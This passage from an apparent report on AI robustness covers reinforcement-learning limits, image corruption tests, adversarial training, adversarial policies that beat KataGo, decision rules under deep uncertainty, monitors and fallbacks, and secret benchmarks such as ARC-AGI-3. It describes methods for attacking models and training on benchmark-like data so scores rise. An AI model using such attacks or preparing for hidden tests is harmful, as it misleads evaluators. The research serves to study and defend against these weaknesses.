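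*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical experience with such training, found that it did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result. That decision may have been sensible for their own system, but the result does not settle the general question, because they used only 30 problems and did not test ProRL's method.

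#### Tasks with several steps

The answer may also depend on the task. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model could solve five that the base model could not, and could no longer solve one that the base model could. On 100 maths problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

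Zhai and colleagues regard the first result as a real expansion, but the numbers are too small to confirm this. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. Their comparison with supervised training, in which a model imitates expert examples, provides stronger evidence. After training on the same 200 questions, the model trained by reinforcement could solve nine dependent-search questions that the imitating model could not, and the imitating model could solve only one that the reinforcement-trained model could not.

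#### The state of the question in 2026

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure ability. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has only a 23% chance of being solved in 256 attempts, so researchers will usually count it as unsolvable. If training raises the rate to one in fifty, the problem will almost always count as solvable. Researchers may disagree about whether this is a new ability or a better chance of finding an old one, but in both cases a user who can make 256 attempts is more likely to get a solution.

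Most of the experiments now support a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues' original one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems often reduces the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts, though it can also enable the model to solve some new ones. Changes to the method can prevent the net loss. It is still unclear how much training for longer helps. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold for larger models or more varied training.

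Whether the loss matters depends on what the model is used for. A user who asks once and takes the first answer benefits from a higher pass@1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the problems most at risk are those a model solves only occasionally, and that repeated attempts and automatic checking are most useful on these same problems. A system that searches through many candidate solutions could therefore do worse after training that raised its model's pass@1.

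## Training against listed disturbances and meeting others

Developers can also optimise for robustness itself. They list some disturbances, train a model on examples altered in those ways, and test it on other examples altered in the same ways. Their list is then a known target, like the list of disturbances in Kitano's measure, and a model can do very well on it while remaining fragile to disturbances that aren't on it.

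### Two kinds of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared image classifiers with people. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. They gave 82,880 answers over 12 experiments, each with a different kind of distortion. Three standard networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on greyscale pictures, but worse on blurred, rotated or noisy ones.

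The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin, but the training often did not help with other distortions, even very similar ones. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. When a network trained on one of these was tested on the other, it scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 categories.

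Training on more kinds of distortion did not prepare networks for a kind left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on the eight kinds they were trained on. On the noise left out of their training, they scored between 11% and 14%, whereas a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

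The comparison with people is weaker for salt-and-pepper noise, because the participants were never tested on it. Geirhos and colleagues say only that informal comparisons suggest people would find the two kinds of noise about equally hard. The networks failed regardless of how well people would have done. But these networks date from 2018 and were trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, and their scores do not describe the models of 2025 and 2026. The training data for models such as CLIP may well have included noisy pictures.

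### Measuring similarity

ImageNet-C is a widely used robustness test that applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur and simulated weather. To keep the test fair, developers usually leave these exact corruptions out of their training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture, for example, produces an image that looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such geometric alterations did better on motion blur without having trained on it, but networks trained on colour alterations showed no such improvement.

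To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary pictures. Its last hidden layer turns each picture x into a list of numbers, h(x), which the network uses to classify it. They described an alteration t by how much it changes those numbers on average:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two alterations are similar if they change the numbers in similar ways, even if they work differently. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

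distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

where a ranges over 100,000 random alterations that the training method might produce, and f(c) is the average for the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration, not the average one, because a network can learn from a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the networks kept handling impulse noise well until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

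They then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer mistakes on a corruption if their training had included something similar. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

This suggested that methods with good scores on ImageNet-C might do worse on other corruptions. To find out, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with ordinary training found both sets about equally hard. The table gives the error rates for some of the methods they tested:

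| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

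Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of a picture, and AugMix combines many common alterations. The two scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the ImageNet-C scores alone.

Five networks that did not rely mainly on altered training pictures showed no consistent drop on the new corruptions, so these were not simply harder. But the size of the remaining gains depends on which corruptions a test includes. Without two of the ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

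### Training against the worst change

An attacker looks for the most harmful change, which random alterations may never produce. In adversarial training, developers therefore look for it too and train the model on the result. They try to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r in S of L(f_θ(x + r), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model f. L is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer, and S is the set of changes r that the attacker may make. This is called a minimax problem because the attacker maximises the penalty while the developer minimises it. In practice, a program alternates between searching S for a change that greatly increases the penalty on a training picture and adjusting θ to reduce the penalty on the altered picture. The search is approximate, so it may miss the worst change.

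S usually limits the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) describes the L∞ distance as the largest change to any one coordinate, such as a pixel, and L2 as the ordinary straight-line distance. L1, also a common choice, adds up the sizes of all the changes. A small L∞ limit permits a faint pattern across the whole picture, while an L1 limit permits a large change to a few pixels. S plays the same role as the range D_M in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, and the training does not directly reward robustness to changes outside S.

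#### Why protection may not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that protection against one class of change can rule out protection against another. They used Tsipras and colleagues' invented case of one strong feature and many weak ones. With the same figures as before (10,000 weak features with means of 0.03 or −0.03), the accuracy of two simple models is as follows:

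| What the model uses | Attacker may move every feature by 0.06 (L∞) | Attacker may move features by 2 in total (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.86% |

The L∞ attacker can reverse only the weak features, as before. The L1 attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but a total movement of 2 makes almost no difference to 10,000 weak features.

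No model can do well against both attacks. Suppose the L∞ attacker takes examples of class +1 and reverses their weak features, while the L1 attacker takes examples of class −1 and reverses their strong feature. Both groups now have a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features with a mean of −0.03. A model cannot tell the groups apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same happens with the classes swapped. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, the same as always giving one answer.

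The conflict was much milder on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and it classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under those attacks. When the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 for each picture, the network's accuracy fell to 16.4%. A network trained against both kinds of attack reached 61.1%. It could have reached 66.2% without the conflict, which is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on L1 alone.

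A model trained against two kinds of attack can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. Another network was trained against L∞ changes and against small rotations and shifts, but not against combinations of the two. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each picture, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

Training can also protect a network against the search method instead of the changes that method is meant to find. The usual search follows the gradient, the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, and it seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that used gradients. But the training had flattened the penalty around many pictures, so the search had no slope to follow. Methods that did not need gradients still found harmful changes and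 reduced the network's accuracy to about half.

#### Attacks withheld from training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far protection extends beyond the listed disturbances by testing networks on six kinds of attack left out of their training. These included warping, simulated fog and snow, and changes to a picture's compressed form. For each attack, they compared a network's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means the two accuracies were equal.

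The table gives their results for networks trained on L∞ attacks of increasing size, using 100 categories of ImageNet:

| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
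| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small L∞ attacks also protected the network against the withheld attacks. Once the training attacks exceeded a size of about 4 to 8, the L∞ score kept rising but the average score on the withheld attacks fell. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have chosen size 16, which gave less protection against the other attacks and lower accuracy on unaltered pictures than size 4.

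Training against L2 attacks worked better, with an average of up to 50.7 on the withheld attacks. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice the computing power but raised the average only to 50.9. The gain may have been small because the two classes overlap, since training against L∞ alone raised the score against L2 from 17.2 to as much as 73.6.

Adversarial training has improved since 2019. But the attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model were L∞ attacks, so its score does not measure how well it would handle fog or warping.

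### The Go programs

The board game Go is a fuller test of whether developers can remove a known weakness. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the rules limit what an opponent can do. The best programs are far stronger than any human. They learn mainly by playing against themselves, so they already train against a very strong opponent, but that opponent has the same weaknesses they do.

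Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they added a rule to KataGo to prevent this, that opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they trained a new opponent against the patched program, it found another weakness: KataGo misjudged large ring-shaped groups of stones.

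A program's strength depends partly on how many positions it examines before each move. When KataGo examines 4,096 positions, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million positions, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The opponent was good at exposing one weakness, but it was poor at Go overall and lost to human amateurs.

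Two other very strong Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of the opponent's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

#### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original opponent then won none of 50 test games. Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, and the opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move.

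Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more than twice as much of the special training, along with two others. For the second, they trained KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the latest version of the other. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble with large rings.

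New opponents beat all three:

| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defended program | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows describe different opponents, so the win rates can't be used to rank the defences. The 91% came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gave away stones for no benefit. The other four opponents used variations on the ring. The vision transformer had the same weakness as KataGo, which suggests that convolutional networks were not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the way the programs learn by playing against themselves.

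The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier opponent from the same series, as long as it examined at least 16 positions per move. The new opponent that won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, a setting at which the original opponent had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. Attacks also took more computing power than before, but training that new opponent still took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program, and training the one that won 42% at 65,536 positions took 26%.

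Human players have little trouble with the variations. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the differences subtle and that each variation is about as hard to defend against as the others. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings in its training without learning what they had in common. The newest version the researchers attacked dates from May 2024, so these win rates do not show how KataGo would perform in 2026.

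### Would a longer list be enough?

One reply to these results is that the lists were too short. Training on one disturbance also protects a model against similar ones, so it may not need to train on every possible disturbance. If the list included enough different disturbances, most new ones would resemble one the model had trained on.

Several results support this. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, methods that combined many kinds of alteration generally kept more of their gains on the new corruptions, and adding unrelated alterations did little harm. Training against L2 attacks more than tripled the average score on attacks that Kang and colleagues withheld. OpenAI's robot hand, trained on many random variations in a simulator, could still turn a cube while wearing a rubber glove.

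Other results show that a longer list is not necessarily a better one. Eight kinds of picture did not prepare Geirhos and colleagues' networks for a new kind of noise, and adding L∞ attacks to L2 attacks hardly helped. A simple calculation shows why variety matters more than length. Suppose that training on any one disturbance protects against 2% of all possible disturbances. If a developer picks 100 independently from the whole range, together they cover

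1 − 0.98^100

or about 87%. But if all 100 come from a part of the range that makes up 30% of the possibilities, they cannot cover more than 30%, and adding another thousand would not change that. In practice nobody knows the whole range, so nobody can calculate how much of it a list covers.

The value of 87% coverage also depends on where the disturbances come from. If weather or worn cameras produce them more or less at random, the model will cope with most of them. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the remaining 13%, as the Go opponents did. Pests can have the same effect unintentionally, as when planthoppers overcame one resistance gene after another in rice.

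Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Their nine rounds do not rule this out, because every opponent attacked the same basic weakness and so added little variety to the collection. Learning to resist the known attacks took little computing power, but finding new ones took 18 times as much, so the team recommends developing faster ways to find attacks.

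## Designing and testing for conditions nobody has listed

A faster search would add more attacks to a developer's list, but no search finds them all. Decision theorists study a similar problem called deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Several of their decision rules do not require people to settle on one forecast.

### Worst case and regret

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the best-known of these rules in 1945. For each option, find the worst result that could follow, then choose the option whose worst result is best:

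max over d of [ min over s in S of f(d, s) ]

Here d is a decision, S is the set of possible states of the world, and f(d, s) is the reward. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates the worst-case rule with four sealed envelopes and lets the reader open only one. One holds either 201 or 202 dollars. Another holds one of six amounts, from 2 dollars to 500 million dollars. Under this rule, the first envelope is better than the second because 201 is more than 2. Few people would agree, and Sniedovich calls the rule extremely conservative.

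Minimax regret selects the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Roy, in *Robustness for Operations Research and Decision Aiding*, defines the absolute regret of a choice as the difference between its cost in the scenario that occurs and the cost of the best choice for that scenario. Someone who takes the envelope with 201 dollars could miss out on almost 500 million, while someone who takes the other could miss out on at most 784 dollars, because no other envelope holds more than 786. Minimax regret therefore favours the gamble.

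Both rules depend entirely on extreme scenarios. Roy advised on a water network for a new urban district. Engineers had designed it to be as cheap as possible for one 30-year forecast of demand. If demand were much higher, the city would have to dig up the streets again, so planning for a range of scenarios was clearly better. But if analysts build that range by combining extreme assumptions, a single very unlikely scenario can determine the whole design, and removing that scenario can lead to a very different network.

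### A set of forecasts

Distributionally robust optimisation is less extreme. The designer keeps probabilities but considers a set of distributions 𝒫 instead of one, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

min over d of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(d, x)] ]

Training a model to do as well as possible in the hospital where it does worst follows this rule, treating each hospital as a separate distribution.

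The two regions that share one unit of fire protection show how the rules differ. The loss from a fire is 1 divided by the share of protection in the region where it starts, and the forecast probability p that it starts in the first region is 0.9. If Wald's rule is applied to where the fire starts, p has no effect. The worst case is a fire in the region with less protection, so the best split is equal.

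Suppose instead that p can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. If the first region has more than half the protection, the expected loss is highest when p is 0.6, because more fires then start in the less protected region. The designer therefore minimises 0.6/s + 0.4/(1 − s), where s is the first region's share. The best shares are in the ratio √0.6 to √0.4, which gives about 0.55 and 0.45. Minimax regret over the same range gives the first region about 0.645, which keeps the loss within 0.08 of the best achievable for every p in the range.

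| Rule | First region's share | Expected loss if p = 0.9 | If p = 0.6 | If p = 0.1 (forecast reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forecast | 0.75 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.73 |
| Minimax regret, p from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.645 | 1.68 | 2.06 | 2.69 |
| Distributionally robust, p from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Worst case, ignoring probabilities | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Compared with the split that is best for the forecast, the distributionally robust split loses 0.26 more if the forecast is right and 1.55 less if it is reversed. A reversal lies outside the range the designer considered, so the protection against it is a by-product of moving closer to an equal split.

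The result is sensitive to the range, so the designer must still forecast how far p might vary, though not p itself. With p between 0.8 and 0.9, the first region would get two-thirds of the protection, and the loss after a reversal would be 2.85. Once the range includes 0.5, the split is equal.

### The info-gap method

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method for people who cannot supply such a range. It starts from a best estimate ũ and a result that the decision has to achieve, r_c, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before the decision failed. Let U(α, ũ) be the set of possibilities within a distance α of the estimate. The set grows as α increases. The robustness of a decision d is

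α̂(d) = the largest α for which f(d, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α, ũ)

and the method recommends the decision with the largest α̂.

In the fire example, suppose the estimate of p is 0.9 and the expected loss must not exceed 1.8. The best split for the forecast meets this limit as long as p is at least 0.825, so its robustness is 0.075. A split of two-thirds and one-third meets it as long as p is at least 0.8, so its robustness is 0.1, the highest that any split can achieve. If the limit were 1.6, only the best split for the forecast would meet it, and any fall in p would push the expected loss above the limit, so its robustness would be zero.

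Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, finds the same thing in a beam fixed at one end. The designer has a set amount of material and chooses how thick to make the beam at each point. A beam that tapers in a straight line towards its tip has the lowest maximum stress, σ*. If the stress must not exceed some limit σ_c, Ben-Haim's formulas imply that the beam can carry an excess load of

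(σ_c/σ*) − 1

as a fraction of the expected load. A designer who insists on the lowest possible stress gets no tolerance for error, and one who accepts 20% more stress can tolerate 20% more load. Ben-Haim concludes that designers should prefer good performance to the best. In this example, though, the same taper is the most robust shape whatever the limit. Only the demand on it changes.

#### Does it search only near the estimate?

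Sniedovich objects that info-gap does not account for severe uncertainty. He proves that once the set of possibilities extends slightly past the point where the most robust decision fails, enlarging it further does not change the method's answer. In the fire example, the method's answer is two-thirds and one-third whether p could fall to 0.7 or to zero. If p is really 0.1, this split loses 2.85. The reverse split would lose only 1.65, but its robustness is zero because it fails even when p equals the estimate. Sniedovich argues that an estimate made under severe uncertainty is likely to be substantially wrong, so searching around it reveals little.

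He also proves that info-gap is a special case of Wald's rule, in which the decision-maker chooses α along with the decision. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* equates info-gap's measure with an older one, the radius of stability, which is the distance from a system's normal condition to the nearest failure.

Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually expand without limit. He accepts that a different estimate would usually lead to a different decision, but denies that the method assumes the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. He also argues that info-gap and the worst-case rule can recommend different things even when the range is known. The fire example supports this. With p between 0.6 and 0.9, no split can guarantee a loss of 1.8 or less. The distributionally robust split never achieves it,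 so it is a poor choice for someone who needs a loss that low. The split of two-thirds and one-third achieves it whenever p is at least 0.8.

Under certain conditions, a more robust decision is also more likely to succeed, whatever the unknown probabilities. For instance, if any other split that favours the first region meets the limit, the two-thirds split does too. Ben-Haim (2012) claims only that robust decisions are sometimes good bets, and the reverse split shows why the word "sometimes" is needed.

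Ben-Haim has shown that his method answers a useful question, but not that it escapes Sniedovich's objection. The sets can expand forever, but once every decision has failed, anything further out doesn't affect the choice. A designer who calculates a robustness of 0.1 knows how large an error is tolerable but still doesn't know the size of the actual error. Sniedovich recommends repeating the analysis from very different estimates, which would at least show that the reverse split is sometimes better.

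In Roy's own compromise, the decision-maker sets a goal to reach in as many scenarios as possible and a looser limit that the result may not exceed in any scenario. With p from 0.6 to 0.9, a goal of 1.8 and a limit of 2.1, this again gives two-thirds and one-third. The limit holds only for scenarios that somebody has included.

### Margins and barriers

Engineers can also build in protection that depends on a disturbance's effect instead of its cause. Margins are the simplest kind. In Ben-Haim's beam, stress falls with the square of the amount of material, so 10% more material lets the beam carry 21% more load at the same stress (ignoring its own weight). The extra capacity is available whether the load comes from snow, a crowd or an unplanned machine.

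A margin fails when the disturbance is too large, as the 2011 tsunami was for the seawalls, or when the disturbance acts in a way the margin does not cover. A beam with plenty of spare strength may still shake dangerously if a motor vibrates at the beam's natural frequency. People also use margins up. An owner who sees that a beam has carried every load so far may put more on it, until it has no spare strength left for an unexpected load.

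Barriers such as firebreaks limit how far a failure spreads. A software company can send each update to 1% of its customers' machines and wait a day before sending it to the rest. A fault that crashes computers at once, like CrowdStrike's in 2024, then crashes only that 1%, even if the company did not foresee it. The delay is useless against a fault that appears only on a later date, because by then every machine has the update. If the update repairs a security hole, the delay also leaves the other 99% exposed for another day.

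Barriers can also keep out help. At the clinic where staff had overlapping skills, separating them into units to contain an infection would have stopped them from switching jobs to cover the rush at reception.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and falling back

Some systems are designed to detect conditions they cannot handle and switch to safer behaviour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers mostly from the aerospace, rail and car industries, divides the conditions a machine-learning component may meet into four zones. In the innermost zone the component works as intended, and in the second it still works although conditions are abnormal. In the third it fails, but the rest of the system prevents an overall failure. In the outermost zone the whole system fails.

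The third zone requires a monitor and a fallback. A monitor can compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. It can also record which of a network's artificial neurons respond to the training examples, then look for new combinations when the network processes incoming data. Delseny and colleagues warned that such detectors were still a research topic and that nobody could guarantee their reliability.

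Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs may raise mostly false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Staff who find that about 98% of alarms are false may stop responding to them. The 95% figure is also doubtful, because developers can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs they already have.

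Some shifts leave the inputs looking normal. A detector that compares patients' symptoms with the training data would not have shown that a dry cough had become weaker evidence of COVID-19 by late 2022.

When an alarm sounds, the system can switch from the learned controller to a simpler one that performs worse but that engineers can verify. Alternatively, two units can do the same job, with the system entering a safe state if their outputs differ.

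The benefit depends on the monitor as much as on the fallback. System A scores 98 under its target condition and 40 under any other. Suppose it has a fallback that scores 70 everywhere, and a monitor that detects 80% of other conditions and raises a false alarm 5% of the time under the target condition. The combined system then averages 96.6 under the target condition and 64 elsewhere. It gains 24 points when conditions change and loses only 1.4 when they don't, but System B still scores higher under changed conditions, at 85.

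A train can usually stop if its controller fails, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. The simpler controller may also take over too late to recover. And there may be no adequate simple alternative, because engineers generally turn to machine learning for tasks that no conventional method does as well, as Delseny and colleagues note. If the backup is another learned model, its developers can make the two less likely to fail together by varying the training data, model type, software, sensors or hardware.

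### Breaking things on purpose

Developers can check some of these protections by causing faults deliberately, a practice called fault injection. Netflix engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours. In such a test, engineers usually start by choosing a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests the system answers. They then disable something in a small part of the live system, compare that part with an undisturbed one, and stop the test if service falls too far.

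Switching off a server simulates any event that would stop it, from a power cut to a spilled drink. Doing this in the live system also reveals dependencies that engineers forgot to include in a test copy. But a stopped server is easier to deal with than one that keeps running and returns wrong answers, so a system may survive thousands of shutdowns and still be vulnerable to corrupted data. Shutting down servers one at a time also doesn't test combinations of failures, and a hundred servers can fail in 161,700 different groups of three. Where a single failure could kill someone, engineers have to inject faults in a simulator or on a test rig, and so lose the advantage of testing the real system.

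A test in a new place can expose differences that nobody would have thought to inject, which is why Physical Intelligence tried its cleaning robot in homes that were not in its training data. The number of places matters more than the number of trials, because a thousand runs in one kitchen would reveal little about other kitchens. Even if a robot succeeds in all of 20 randomly chosen homes, its true failure rate across such homes could still be almost 14% (at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to the kinds of homes the testers could have chosen, so it may not hold in a country where no tester lives.

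### Keeping the test secret

Once testers publish a disturbance, developers can train for it, as they did with the corruptions and attacks in standard image tests. Testers can instead keep their examples private, run the models themselves and report only the scores. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation does this with its ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles are meant to be unlike anything in a model's training.

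The foundation found that keeping puzzles private was not enough. In its first two tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every private puzzle was different, but all were similar in kind to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, the paper that introduced the third test, explains how developers could exploit this. A model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model will have seen something close to most of the private ones.

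The foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention the colours or name the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much the training raised its score. The paper recommends that private tests differ in kind from any public examples.

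### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and must discover from the results what each action does and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who had never seen the game.

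The designers also tested whether the games were different from each other. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate programs had 400 and 600 lines, a joint program of 500 lines would suggest that the games were too similar.

In March 2026 people could solve every game, while the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the same day it also scored 99.9%, in a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results at several settings for how much the model reasons:

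| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit in the context window. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect from these features with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

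The two harnesses measure different things, so only scores from the same harness show progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

#### What the scores say about novelty

Astra's scores are strong evidence that an AI system can work out unstated rules in games its developers had not seen. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after learning to solve the games, but it says Astra has surpassed people on this measure.

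Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise came from a general ability to handle novelty and how much from preparation for the test. The games were secret, but their format had been public since March, along with sample games. Developers could have built thousands of similar ones, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier tests. A fair check would be a test in a new format, run before developers had time to prepare for it.

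The difference between the harnesses is a sign of fragility. At low effort, changing how the model's memory worked moved the score by 80 points, with the same model and games. By Freiesleben and Grote's definition, Astra's performance was robust to new games but not to a change of harness. A company that uses the model in its own software may get results like those from either harness.

The games also leave out much of what makes unforeseen conditions dangerous. ARC Prize notes that their rules and goals are fixed and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Because every game is new, the games also don't test whether a system can detect an unannounced change in familiar conditions, such as a different X-ray machine at a hospital that already uses a model to read its scans.

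### The EU's robustness duty

The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it sets no thresholds. The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

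By then, companies will need to know what counts as robust. *Lost in Vagueness* reports that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. The paper calls for standards in each field that identify the relevant disturbances, which for medical scans might include the scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. It also proposes a shared collection of tests that companies could add to, to keep the standards up to date.

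With a precise list of conditions, a company knows what it must do and an inspector knows what to check. But developers can also train for the listed conditions, and adding more only changes what they train for. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, goes further by including "unexpected situations" among the things a system should withstand. No system could perform well in all of them, but the recital also suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it goes outside set boundaries. An inspector can test these mechanisms by putting the system in conditions its developers were not told about and checking whether it stops.

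A secret test needs an inspector who is independent of the developer. For most of the uses listed in the Act itself, companies assess their own systems, so they would know the test in advance. Many medical devices already need approval from an outside body, which could keep some of its tests secret.
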